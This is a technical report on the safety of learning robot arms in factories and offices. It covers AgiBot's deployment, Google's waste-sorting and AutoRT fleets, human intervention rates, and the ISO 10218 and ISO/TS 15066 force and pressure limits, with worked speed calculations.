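AgiBot has not disclosed whether its robots at Longcheer change their policies during a shift. Engineers most likely retrain the robots between products and then leave the policy fixed. The November announcement promised fast retraining when a task or product changes, and Yi reports that retraining for a new tablet model takes less than four hours.

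AgiBot does have a system that learns during use. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy. The robots sent their experience, including human corrections, to a central program, which updated the policy and sent it back. Their tasks included restocking groceries and making tea, and the average success rate reached 95%. At that rate, the six-day run at Longcheer would have produced about 3,200 failures instead of six. Making tea takes several minutes and is much harder than loading a tablet, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the factory policies were fixed.

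It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the 2026 deployment. AgiBot's April release mentions the method once, alongside simulation-based validation and on-device intelligence, without linking it to a particular skill. The June release names no training method. In December 2025, AgiBot said that imitation learning covers about 80% of common tasks, and that training also includes simulation and reinforcement learning on partners' pilot lines. Reinforcement learning therefore had some role, by the company's account, but the policy that loads the tablets may have come mostly from imitation learning.

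The safeguards a plant needs depend on whether the policy keeps changing after testing. If engineers test a fixed policy for a week and record the highest forces, those records still describe the policy they use the next day. If the policy has changed since the tests, the plant needs either new tests or limits outside the policy's control. The reward in Wang and colleagues' system depends only on success, not on force.

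### What AgiBot has disclosed about force and people

At the G2's launch, AGIBOT said the arms have torque sensors along their whole length and respond to outside forces through impedance control. It demonstrated this by pushing an arm with a raw egg. The demonstration shows that the arm yields to a light push, but not what happens when a moving arm hits something, and it included no force measurement in newtons.

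AGIBOT (2025) lists a rated payload of 5 kg per arm. Holding that weight requires at least 49 N, so the arm's motors are strong enough to press a tablet much harder than necessary. The actual force depends on the controller's stiffness and on how far the target lies beyond the point of contact, for instance when a tablet catches on the rim of the fixture.

In its user manual, AGIBOT tells people to activate the emergency stop before maintenance. The company added emergency-stop instructions on February 14, 2026, according to the change log in one copy of the manual (AGIBOT, 2026). The robots had been in Longcheer's factory for stress tests since December, although the stop itself may be older than the instructions.

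The April release describes the robots as working alongside human operators, and the June release lists human operators among the conditions on the line. Neither release gives a force limit, a stiffness, a maximum arm speed, or a count of collisions and damaged tablets. Neither mentions fences, scanners, a minimum distance from workers or a safety-rated function. The line may have all of these protections, and legal limits for robots near workers may require some of them, but readers can't assess them from the two releases.

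More information is public about a heavier model, the G2 Max, which carries 40 kg. A Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *既能拎40公斤重，又能拿捏0.5毫米精度* (2026), lists laser scanners, ultrasonic sensors, a contact-sensitive edge around the base and an emergency stop. AgiBot announced a different model at Longcheer, so the list doesn't show which safety features that robot has.

Other companies have published more about comparable work. Neuromeka, a Korean robot maker, ran learned controllers on its own electric-motor line, in an unfenced space shared with workers. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports the cycle time with and without pauses for safety and material handling, so readers can see how much working near people reduces output. Siemens used 2,535 recorded episodes to adapt a pretrained policy to a packaging task at its Erlangen factory. *A Factory-Floor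 Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the method and the recurring failures.

### The claim to be first

The November press release, as I-Connect007 published it, calls the pilot "the first application of real-world reinforcement learning in real industrial robotics". The Robot Report made the narrower claim that it was AgiBot's own first application on an active line.

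The broad version is hard to defend because researchers had used reinforcement learning for industrial insertion for years, and Siemens took part in much of that work. Luo himself was lead author of a 2018 paper on robotic assembly of rigid and deformable objects. A 2019 paper, *Reinforcement Learning on Variable Impedance Controller for High-Precision Robotic Assembly*, fed force and torque measurements into the learning process and addressed a problem close to SHaRe-RL's. Others trained arms to insert industrial connectors using camera images. The Southwest Research Institute also built a learned force-control policy for assembly, which it describes running on a UR10e, a larger relative of the arm in SHaRe-RL.

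The 2021 large-scale study of connector assembly, associated with the robotics software company Intrinsic, weakens the claim further. It applied reinforcement learning to insertion tasks with real arms and industrial parts, well beyond a single laboratory demonstration, before AgiBot's pilot.

AgiBot may still have been the first to train robot arms by reinforcement learning on a manufacturer's pilot line, since most earlier work took place in research cells. To establish this, the company would have to show that the arms learned there, on the task they then performed in production. AgiBot asserts this in its announcements but doesn't include the training curves, attempt counts or force records that Stranghöner and colleagues and other research groups routinely publish.

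## Learning with little supervision: Google's robot fleets

AgiBot has not published how many engineers stand by its robots or how often they step in. Those numbers matter more as a fleet grows. A laboratory training one arm can keep someone next to the stop button, but few could pay twenty people to watch twenty arms for months. Google's researchers faced this problem early, first with arms fixed in front of bins and later with mobile robots that sorted waste in office buildings.

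### What has to replace the operator

Ibarz and colleagues, who drew on Google's earlier fleets, call the usual arrangement of one operator per robot tedious but effective. The operator stops the arm when a movement looks dangerous, puts objects back and restarts the robot after a fault. Having one operator per robot isn't practical when learning from camera images takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. One grasping policy learned from about 500,000 attempts. At 30 seconds each, those would take more than 4,000 hours, or two working years for one person. Google ran seven arms day and night, with one operator for all of them.

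Something else then had to do each of the operator's jobs. The action checks and force sensor described earlier stopped the arm, and raised or sloping sides kept the objects in the bin. Resetting was simple to script because the arm only had to open its gripper above the bin and return to its starting position. The program judged success by checking how far the gripper had closed and comparing camera images.

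Few tasks are this convenient to reset. In a hockey experiment, a person had to put the puck back after each shot, and in a walking experiment, a person had to bring a legged robot back to its start. Both experiments ended after fewer than 1,000 attempts because the people resetting them began to have back pain.

### Jerky motion and worn fingers

Running a fleet day and night also wears out the robots, and random exploration makes this worse. Ibarz and colleagues list several ways to smooth the exploration, including penalizing jerky motion, using noise that changes gradually, and passing the commands through a filter that averages each one with those before it. Suppose the noise shifts the arm's target 10 mm forwards and 10 mm backwards at alternate steps. A filter that combines 20% of the new command with 80% of its own previous output reduces each shift to about 1 mm. But if the policy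 commands 10 mm forwards at every step, the output reaches about 9 mm within ten steps. The filter therefore protects the gearbox but doesn't prevent a sustained push into the side of a bin.

Parts also wear when every movement stays within its limits, and this wear would not trigger any force or workspace limit. On one arm, finger wear cut the performance of the best grasping policy by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. At 30 seconds per grasp, 800 grasps take less than seven hours, so an arm could lose this much overnight.

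Wear can also distort comparisons between policies. If engineers test the old policy with fresh fingers and the new one with worn fingers, they may reject the better policy. Ibarz and colleagues recommend testing policies side by side under the same conditions. They also advise checking the recorded data, after finding that the ceiling lights had switched off for part of the night and the arms had been learning from very dark images.

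### The waste-sorting robots

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of 23 robots that worked in three office buildings. Each robot had a seven-joint arm and a two-finger gripper on a wheeled base. It drove to a waste station with trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and moved misplaced objects to the right tray. The reward was 1 for a correctly sorted object and 0 otherwise.

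The policy chose an arm or base movement only once a second. An arm moving at 0.2 m/s, for example, travels 20 cm between decisions, so the policy couldn't react in time to an unexpected contact. Herzog and colleagues relied on three lower-level safeguards.

### A box around the bins

The first safeguard restricts the actions the policy can choose. The program draws 128 random candidates near the robot's current pose, and a critic estimates how likely each one is to lead to success. The program keeps the best 13, draws another 128 around them and carries out the one with the highest score. If a candidate lies outside the permitted region, the program moves it to the region's edge before the critic scores it. For example, if the region ends 60 cm from the robot and a candidate would reach 70 cm, the critic scores a reach of 60 cm instead.

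The gripper's region is a box containing the trays and the space above them, and the gripper may not point upwards. The base's region is a rectangle on the floor in front of the station. The gripper moves in straight lines, and a straight line between two points in a box stays inside the box, so checking the target also covers the gripper's path.

The box does not cover the elbow, which can swing outside while the gripper is inside. The base can also leave its rectangle, because it travels along two half-circles. On a 40 cm move along the rectangle's edge, each half-circle would be 20 cm across, so one could extend 10 cm beyond the edge. Inside the box, this check does not prevent the arm from hitting the rim of a tray or the hand of someone throwing away a cup.

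### A map of obstacles

The second safeguard covers the elbow, the base and the obstacles inside the box. Depth sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and the program turns the readings into a map of small cubes, each either occupied or free. The controller stops a movement before any part of the robot would enter an occupied cube. The arm might complete 12 cm of a 20 cm movement and then wait for the next decision. The fingers are exempt because they have to touch the waste.

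This software check comes with no formal proof that the robot will avoid collisions, and it depends on what the sensors have seen. Clear plastic and glass often give poor depth readings, and the arm can hide whatever is behind it. A person's hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so it may reach the robot before the map shows it. The published rule also mentions only parts of the robot, not objects it holds, and a lunch box gripped by one corner may stick out 20 cm beyond the fingers.

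### A stop at 7 N

The third safeguard stops all motion when contact at the fingers or the held object raises the force at the wrist above 7 N, about the weight of 700 grams. This is much stricter than the 25 N limit for the polishing arm in Aachen. By the earlier impact estimate, however, a 3 kg moving mass would have to approach a hard surface at no more than 1.3 cm/s to keep the first force peak below 7 N. Against something a hundred times softer, such as loosely packed waste, it could move at about 13 cm/s.

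Like any wrist sensor, this one misses contact at the elbow. If the elbow presses against someone the depth sensors cannot detect, both the map and the force stop fail.

The sensor also can't detect the gripper's squeeze. When the gripper's two fingers close on an object, they push with equal and opposite forces, which cancel out before they reach the wrist. The gripper could therefore squeeze a person's finger without triggering the stop. The other safeguards don't prevent this, because the box includes the trays where people put their hands and the map check exempts the gripper's fingers. A limit on the gripper's motor could prevent it, but Herzog and colleagues do not give one.

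The reward also does little to teach the policy to avoid these stops. In Aachen, crossing a limit ended the attempt and reduced the reward by one point. In the waste-sorting fleet, a stop only delays the robot, so the policy may keep hitting the same tray as long as it eventually sorts the object.

### What the fleet achieved

Most of the practice took place in what Herzog and colleagues call robot classrooms, where 20 robots worked at 20 stations the researchers had filled.

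| | Robot classrooms | Office buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 20 | 23 |
| Waste stations | 20 | 30 |
| Duration | 4 months | 14 months |
| Attempts | 540,000 | 32,500 |
| Who supplied the waste | Researchers | Office workers |

The full training set covers 9,527 hours of robot experience. In classroom tests, the final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation and 71% for an improved hand-written program. In two office deployments during the pandemic, when there was little waste, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 52% and 53%. The reduction fell to 39% when more people returned and the waste became more varied.

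These figures support real-world practice, but they provide less evidence about robots near people than the total of 9,527 hours suggests, because about 94% of the attempts took place in the classrooms. The amount of office work is also unclear, because the text reports 3,803 visits to waste stations while the rows of the results table add up to 343. The higher figure fits the 32,500 attempts better, at eight or nine attempts per visit instead of 95. The table may include only the visits at which someone weighed the waste.

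### The work that people still did

People still did a great deal of work, although the robots did not need one operator each. They shuffled the classroom waste several times a day, because the robots could not practise at a fully sorted station. They also looked at images from every attempt and marked whether the robot had sorted an object. If each attempt took five seconds to label, 572,500 attempts would take about 800 hours. The project trained the vision system on another 30,000 images with labelled objects. The researchers also recreated common office scenes in the classrooms and updated the robots' policy every week.

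The labels served as the reward. Like the success-only rewards described earlier, this reward ignored force, so a robot that crushed a cup but put it in the right tray still received a reward of 1.

The appendix includes a picture of the permitted regions, but neither it nor the paper reports how often the safeguards stopped a robot or how many collisions or repairs there were. Readers therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from the 9,527 hours. Even a record of no injuries in that time would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about one injury per 3,200 hours. A fleet of 23 robots working eight hours a day reaches 3,200 hours in about 17 days.

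### Policies that undo each other's work

A second policy that learns to undo what the first one did could replace the people who reshuffle the objects. If the first policy puts a cube into a tray, the second takes it out, and each success sets up an attempt for the other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) summarizes earlier work on learned resets. One method, *Leave No Trace*, trains both policies together and ends an attempt early if the scene seems about to become impossible to restore. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person takes over. With a related method, a robot hand practised for more than 60 hours without a human reset.

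Learned resets work only if the robot can undo its mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a robot cannot uncut food or separate two pieces of welded metal. An object that falls on the floor, out of the arm's reach, has the same effect. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) show how this risk adds up. If each attempt has a probability ε of an irreversible accident, the probability that the robot is still able to practise after n attempts is

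(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that ended practice, 37% of robots would still be practising after 1,000 attempts and fewer than 1% after 5,000. If a person restores the scene after every attempt, an accident spoils only that attempt.

The formula assumes a constant risk. If the policy improves, the risk may fall fast enough that some robots never get trapped. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's simulations, a method that plans ahead learned to avoid the trap, although it often fell in while learning.

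Their test with a simulated Franka arm is closer to the tasks in this report. The arm pushed a cube towards a target on a table. As the researchers moved the target closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. The cube left the table just as often, but no run got stuck. The raised sides of Google's bins serve a similar purpose. For many tasks, adding a barrier around the table is probably more worthwhile than developing a more capable reset policy.

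Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a safety shield that estimates the chance that the robot can still restore the scene and takes over if that chance is too low. It predicted the cubes' falls accurately but prevented hardly any of them. In the hardest setting, 95% of runs still ended with a lost cube, even when the shield had perfect information from the simulator, because the cube was already sliding outwards and the arm couldn't reach around to block it. In such cases, the prediction is useful only for calling a person.

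### AutoRT: written rules and a supervisor

Google later tried to make its fleets less dependent on tasks chosen in advance. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that collected 77,000 attempts over seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots running at peak times. The system gathered training data but did not train policies by reinforcement learning. A simple hand-written picking program made 95% of the attempts and a learned policy only about 1%, so the project provides little evidence about the safety of learned movements.

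In AutoRT, a vision-language model describes what the robot's camera shows, and a language model suggests tasks. The language model receives written rules, partly based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first forbids injuring a human being. Others rule out tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects, electrical devices or anything heavier than a book. AutoRT then prompts a language model a second time to filter the suggestions against the same rules.

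Ahn and colleagues checked 259 suggested tasks and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for a person steering the robot by remote control, who refused them.

When the researchers deliberately asked for unsafe tasks, the filter caught 34 of 36 with the rules and 4 of 36 without them. But the rules apply to the choice of task and not to the movement, so "pick up the cup" is acceptable whether the arm presses on the table with 5 N or 50 N.

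Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) acknowledges that prompting a model with rules cannot guarantee safety. The robots therefore also paused when the force on their joints exceeded a threshold, which Ahn and colleagues do not publish. Like the Franka arm's collision stop, this check covers the elbow. The team also removed dangerous objects from the rooms. Unless a barrier surrounded the robots, at least one person had to keep all of them in sight, and each robot had a physical stop button.

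One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. A supervisor who watches five robots in turn, for three seconds each, leaves each robot unwatched for 12 seconds at a time, long enough for its arm to make several movements. The people available to supervise also steered robots by remote control, and Ahn and colleagues prioritized that work even if the autonomous robots received help less often. The supervisor could stop a robot visibly in trouble, but protection in a sudden collision had to come from the force threshold.

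### Unattended practice in 2026

Newer systems use AI models to do more of the resetting and labelling. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, trained a Franka Panda on eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Their system, FIND, doesn't restore the scene after each attempt. Instead, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the program favours those with the lowest recent success rates. The model then judges each attempt by comparing images from before and after it. In separate tests, the model chose a feasible task in 96 of 100 scenes and judged all 100 results correctly. Each answer took about three to four seconds, which is far too slow for stopping an arm, though fast enough for labelling attempts.

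Reinforcement learning added small corrections to a fixed, pretrained policy. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 72%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times. This was because an object had landed in an awkward position in 21 cases, objects were hard to separate in seven, and an object was out of reach in two.

A person therefore had to step in once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, about what random timing at that average rate would produce. A robot like this would typically get stuck within the first hour if left alone overnight. If each intervention took two minutes, one person working without a break could look after at most six robots.

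Fang and colleagues limit the size of the learned correction but report no limit on force or workspace. The arm's built-in collision stop may have been active. Their count includes only the times someone had to restore the scene, so it would leave out an emergency stop that required no tidying.

Telrandhe and Sharma kept a more detailed record with a small arm they built themselves. Two policies took turns placing a cube in a tray and retrieving it. Both had learned from demonstrations and did not change during the test, so this was not reinforcement learning, but the arm faced the same problem of continuing without a person. The researchers compared two rules. Under the first, the arm kept trying while the cube was within reach. Under the second, it also called a person after two failures in a row.

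| System | Robot time | Human interventions | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 6 h | 30 | 5 |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, simple rule | 31 min | 5 | 10 |
| Telrandhe and Sharma, help after two failures | 20 min | 6 | 18 |
| Herzog and colleagues | 9,527 h | Not reported | Unknown |
| Ahn and colleagues | 7 months, robot hours not given | Not reported | Unknown |

Calling for help after two failures saved no robot time. The arm succeeded in 8 of the 13 attempts to place the cube that directly followed a failed placement, about the same as its overall rate. The samples are small, and five of the six interventions under the second rule came from one session. Under that rule, people spent most of their time dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which a low wall might have prevented.

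The record also gives some idea of wear. For every success, the joints turned through a total of roughly 8,000 degrees, or more than 20 full turns. After the first two sessions, about 20 minutes of robot time, the researchers had to refit a part of the wrist. This was a cheap hobby arm, which wears faster than an industrial one.

Other projects automate the corrections that people make during training. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, and its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as a separate safety layer. That override is still needed because a robot may hit an obstacle or get stuck, two of the reasons that *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* gives for human intervention.

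A low number of interventions can also reflect a carefully prepared workspace or a reliable backup controller. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations record fixed fallback behaviour, human resets and every intervention that stops an action from reaching the robot. Herzog, Ahn, Fang and their colleagues do not report how many actions their safeguards blocked.

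## Contact limits for robots working beside people: ISO 10218

In the cases so far, researchers chose their own force limits, such as 7 N at the wrist for Google's waste-sorting robots and 25 N for the polishing arm in Aachen. Factories where workers share a robot's space have a common reference in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It includes limits on the force and pressure each part of a worker's body may receive.

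### The 2025 edition

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot alone, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025 to replace those of 2011. A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, set out how people and robots may share a workspace and included the limits on contact with the body. Part 2 of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that supplement.

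*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts of the standard. The requirement to limit contact force is in a binding clause, but the tables of limits are in an annex that only gives guidance. A designer could therefore defend other limits, although few are likely to try. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the annex repeats the 2016 methods unchanged.

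The standard covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it assumes that the people there are working adults. ISO counts laboratories and warehouses among these workplaces, so the standard may well cover a university arm that learns beside a researcher. It does not cover robots that serve the public or the driving of a mobile base. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066, writes that Part 2 applies to anyone who assembles an installation, including users who buy the equipment and assemble it themselves.

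### Keeping a distance or limiting the contact

The standard offers two main ways to let an arm move while people are nearby. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to each person, and the arm slows or stops before anyone can touch it. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but only within the body limits. (A third arrangement, hand-guided control, lets a person lead the arm by hand.)

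For the first method, ISO defines a protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Suppose someone walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, the sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 m in that time. An arm approaching at 1 m/s covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. So the two must start at least 0.89 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

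This calculation depends on the arm's top speed and stopping time, but not its path. If a safety-rated function enforces the top speed, the distance stays valid whatever the policy learns. That makes separation the simpler choice for an arm in training. However, the arm stops whenever someone comes close, which would be a nuisance in a method like HIL-SERL, where an operator may stand beside the arm for hours.

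Power and force limiting depends much more on the details of the contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that can recoil. Zanella and colleagues put the dividing line at half a second. Trapping usually starts with an impact, so *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies both limits to it. The first peak in force must stay within the transient limit, and the lasting force must stay within the lower quasi-static limit. DGUV notes that trapped hands and forearms determine the design in most cases.

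### Limits for each part of the body

The limits below are a selection from DGUV's table, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Pressure is in newtons per square centimetre, and a range means the limit varies with the exact spot.

| Body region | Force when trapped | Pressure when trapped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 | No higher | No higher |
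| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 | No higher | No higher |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 | 280 N | 240–340 |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 | 220 N | 280 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 | 320 N | 360–380 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 | 280 N | 380–600 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 | 440 N | 440–500 |

A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. The 140 N limit for a trapped hand is roughly the weight of 14 kg, far above the forces that the learning arms in earlier sections needed for their tasks. Within the hand, the pad of the dominant forefinger has the highest pressure limit and the back of the non-dominant hand has the lowest.

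The limits for the head do not double for brief impacts, and designers may not treat them as permission to let the arm hit someone's face. DGUV requires the layout to prevent contact with the head, or to minimize it where prevention is impossible. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed. In practice, this requires a safety-rated workspace limit that keeps the whole arm, including its elbow, low and away from where people lean in.

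### The volunteers behind the pressure limits

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. Researchers slowly pressed a small plunger with angular edges against the skin and recorded the point at which the pressure began to hurt.

DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds measured in 100 volunteers, so about three quarters of the volunteers would already have begun to feel pain at the permitted pressure. The limits therefore allow some pain, although people often describe them as the level at which pain starts.

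DGUV, which commissioned the Mainz study, attributes only the pressure limits to it, though Zanella and colleagues credit it with the force limits too. For the force limits, the insurers' research institute reviewed 180 published sources, looking for the onset of injuries below the first level of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which covers minor injuries. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling and a small bruise as examples. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from published work, which suggested a factor of at least two.

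In a healthy adult, slow pressure usually hurts before it damages tissue, so a pain threshold leaves some margin against injury. But the threshold is a poor guide to the risk for someone with reduced sensation in a hand, or to the effect of repeated contact on the same spot during a shift. It is also measured by pressing slowly, and the body may respond differently to a blow.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a 2022 experiment in which volunteers began to feel pain below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 but reached the most pain they could bear only above those limits. Even among those who reached that maximum, very few had bruises, and the bruises were minor. This is fairly good evidence that the limits prevent serious harm but not pain.

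### From a force to a speed

An engineer cannot tell from a force limit alone how fast the arm may move. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the method in ISO/TS 15066, which models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring of stiffness k represents the soft tissue.

Suppose the robot approaches at speed v and the body part is at rest. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is m_R·v ÷ (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by then is

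ΔE = ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the combined effective mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The model assumes that all the lost energy goes into the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F ÷ √(μ·k)

For a hand that can recoil, DGUV's figures are F = 2 × 140 = 280 N and k = 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. This example assumes an effective mass of 0.6 kg for the hand and 10 kg for the robot. Then

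μ = (10 × 0.6) ÷ 10.6 = 0.57 kg

v = 280 ÷ √(0.57 × 75,000) = 1.4 m/s

At that speed, the tissue absorbs about half a joule and compresses by 3.7 mm. The hand's mass matters much more than the robot's. Using a 20 kg robot hardly changes the result, because a light hand moves out of the way. Increasing the hand's mass from 0.6 kg to 1 kg lowers the permissible speed to 1.1 m/s.

The result changes most when a table holds the hand in place, because the hand then behaves like a very large mass and μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg. At that mass, the same 280 N limit allows only 0.32 m/s. This speed limits only the first peak of force. Afterwards the arm must reduce its lasting force to 140 N or less, and DGUV requires a way for the trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

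The same arm may pass a contact test at 1.4 m/s when the person's hand is free to move, but fail at 0.4 m/s when there is a table behind the hand. An engineer who programs a fixed path can find the places where the arm could trap someone and slow it down there. A policy that chooses its own path may approach the table from anywhere, so the lower speed limit has to apply wherever trapping is possible.

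### When a sharp edge sets the limit

The formula above uses the force limit, which suits a broad, padded surface. For a small contact area, the engineer replaces F with the permitted pressure multiplied by the area. On the most sensitive spot of the hand, the permitted pressure is 190 N/cm² when the hand is trapped and 380 N/cm² in a brief impact. The pressure limit is stricter than the force limit when the contact area is below 140 N ÷ 190 N/cm² = 0.74 cm², about the size of a small fingernail.

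These figures use the same masses and tissue stiffness as before and assume an even pressure:

| Contact | Area | Force in a brief impact | Speed towards a free hand | Force on a trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, padded surface | 1 cm² or more | 280 N | 1.4 m/s | 140 N |
| Edge of 10 × 1 mm | 0.1 cm² | 38 N | 0.18 m/s | 19 N |
| Corner of 1 mm² | 0.01 cm² | 3.8 N | 0.02 m/s | 1.9 N |

With the edge, the arm has to move at less than a seventh of the speed allowed with the flat surface, and with the corner it can hardly move at all. The steady 10 N in the SERL example is far below the force limit for a hand, but it would exceed the pressure limit on any contact smaller than about 5 mm², such as a connector pin or the tip of a screw.

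Real pressure is uneven and peaks along the edge, so the true limits are stricter than those in this table. The calculation also doesn't make sense for a blade or a needle, and neither the pressure limits nor the force limits can be used to predict when a blade will cut the skin. DGUV (2019) describes the pressure limits as meant for semi-sharp surfaces and the force limits for blunt ones.

Changing the hardware is therefore often a better remedy than slowing the arm. When the pressure is still too high after designers have reduced the force and speed, DGUV tells them to use measures such as larger contact surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper. Rounding the 1 mm edge to a contact width of 5 mm would multiply the permitted force by five, which retraining the policy cannot do.

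### Disputes over the figures

Researchers have criticized the limits as too strict and based on thin evidence. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit severely conservative. One objection is that ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, which is often too high. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact.

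This objection matters for heavy parts of the body. For a 40 kg chest with a force limit of 280 N and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.63 m/s for a 10 kg robot. If the robot's true effective mass is 5 kg, the limit rises by a third, to 0.84 m/s. For a free hand, the same correction raises the limit by only about 3%.

The paper also objects that the method assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not rebound. This objection seems weaker, because the force in the spring model peaks when both masses have the same speed, and what happens afterwards does not change that peak. A better argument for higher speeds would be that real tissue turns part of the energy into heat instead of storing it. An argument for lower speeds is that the formula treats the robot as a freely moving mass and leaves out the motors, which may still be pushing when the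 arm makes contact.

One argument that the limits are too loose is that volunteer studies have not verified all of them. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that tests robot collisions on volunteers, distinguish the values verified in such studies from those based only on literature. DGUV itself says that the force limits and the factor of two are based only on literature, as is much of the protection against impacts.

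DGUV considers both the force limits and the multipliers "sufficiently conservative", but announced further research on them in the same document. ISO noted in 2016 that it expected the values to change in later editions. DGUV and Fraunhofer IFF then measured real impacts, including pendulum blows to the forearm, to check the estimates against data. A later DGUV guideline draws on force and deformation curves for 24 places on the body.

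DGUV has submitted these results to the standards committees for the next revision. But if the 2025 annex is unchanged, as Zanella and colleagues report, the estimates from the literature are still in use nine years after ISO called them provisional. An engineer who expects a contact force close to the limit should probably measure it and leave some margin below the limit.

### Why the assessment covers the whole application

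An arm's data sheet cannot show whether the arm is safe to work beside, because safety also depends on how the arm is used. For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the standard. Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the arm, the tool, the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding equipment. In 2016, Nelson Shea asked a conference whether a weak, force-limited robot would be acceptable if its task was to handle a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

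The workpiece can matter as much as the tool. DGUV considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for force-limited work, because their inertia usually pushes the contact over the limits. An arm that passes its test with a foam block may fail with a steel bracket on the same path at the same speed.

Testers check an application by pressing or driving the robot against a measuring device with a spring and, for some body regions, a soft cover. DGUV specifies at least 1,000 readings a second, 50 times the rate of the control loop of the polishing arm in Aachen. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) also describes test methods for this purpose. Testers measure only the contacts identified in the risk assessment, so someone first has to predict where the arm could hit or trap a person.

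Those predictions go out of date if the policy keeps learning. DGUV lists a program change among the events that can alter the contact forces and calls for new measurements afterwards. Updating a learned policy's weights is arguably such a change, because the policy does the job of a task program. A factory that updated its policy every week, as Google did with its waste-sorting fleet, would then have to repeat its measurements weekly, and an arm that updates its policy during a shift would never have valid measurements.

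A factory that does not want to freeze the robot's policy can instead measure the worst contact that the safety functions allow, with the arm at its highest permitted speed and force and in the worst permitted position. The result holds for every policy that stays within those bounds. The drawback is that the arm has to move more slowly, because it must always move as if the worst contact were about to happen.

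Even this approach depends on the geometry. A policy may learn to grip a bracket by its other end, so that a corner that used to face the gripper points outwards. It may also adopt a posture in which the elbow can trap a person's arm against a shelf. Limiting speed and force doesn't rule out either change, so the engineer also has to restrict the tool's orientation or choose parts and fixtures that are harmless from every side. Programs that check learned motions for collisions can help enforce these restrictions.

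### Why the limit stays outside the policy

Under DGUV's guidance, testers taking these measurements also cannot count force or speed limits that are not safety functions. They have to switch such limits off or assume the worst case. SERL's reference clamp, SHaRe-RL's adaptive force limit and any caution a policy has learned would therefore not count unless they were built to the required reliability.

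If an arm's ordinary software limits it to 10 N but its safety-rated stop triggers at 100 N, the test has to assume 100 N. At that force, contact with the back of a trapped hand must cover at least 0.53 cm² to stay within the pressure limit. The 10 N software limit still makes everyday contacts gentler, but it does not justify using a sharper tool.

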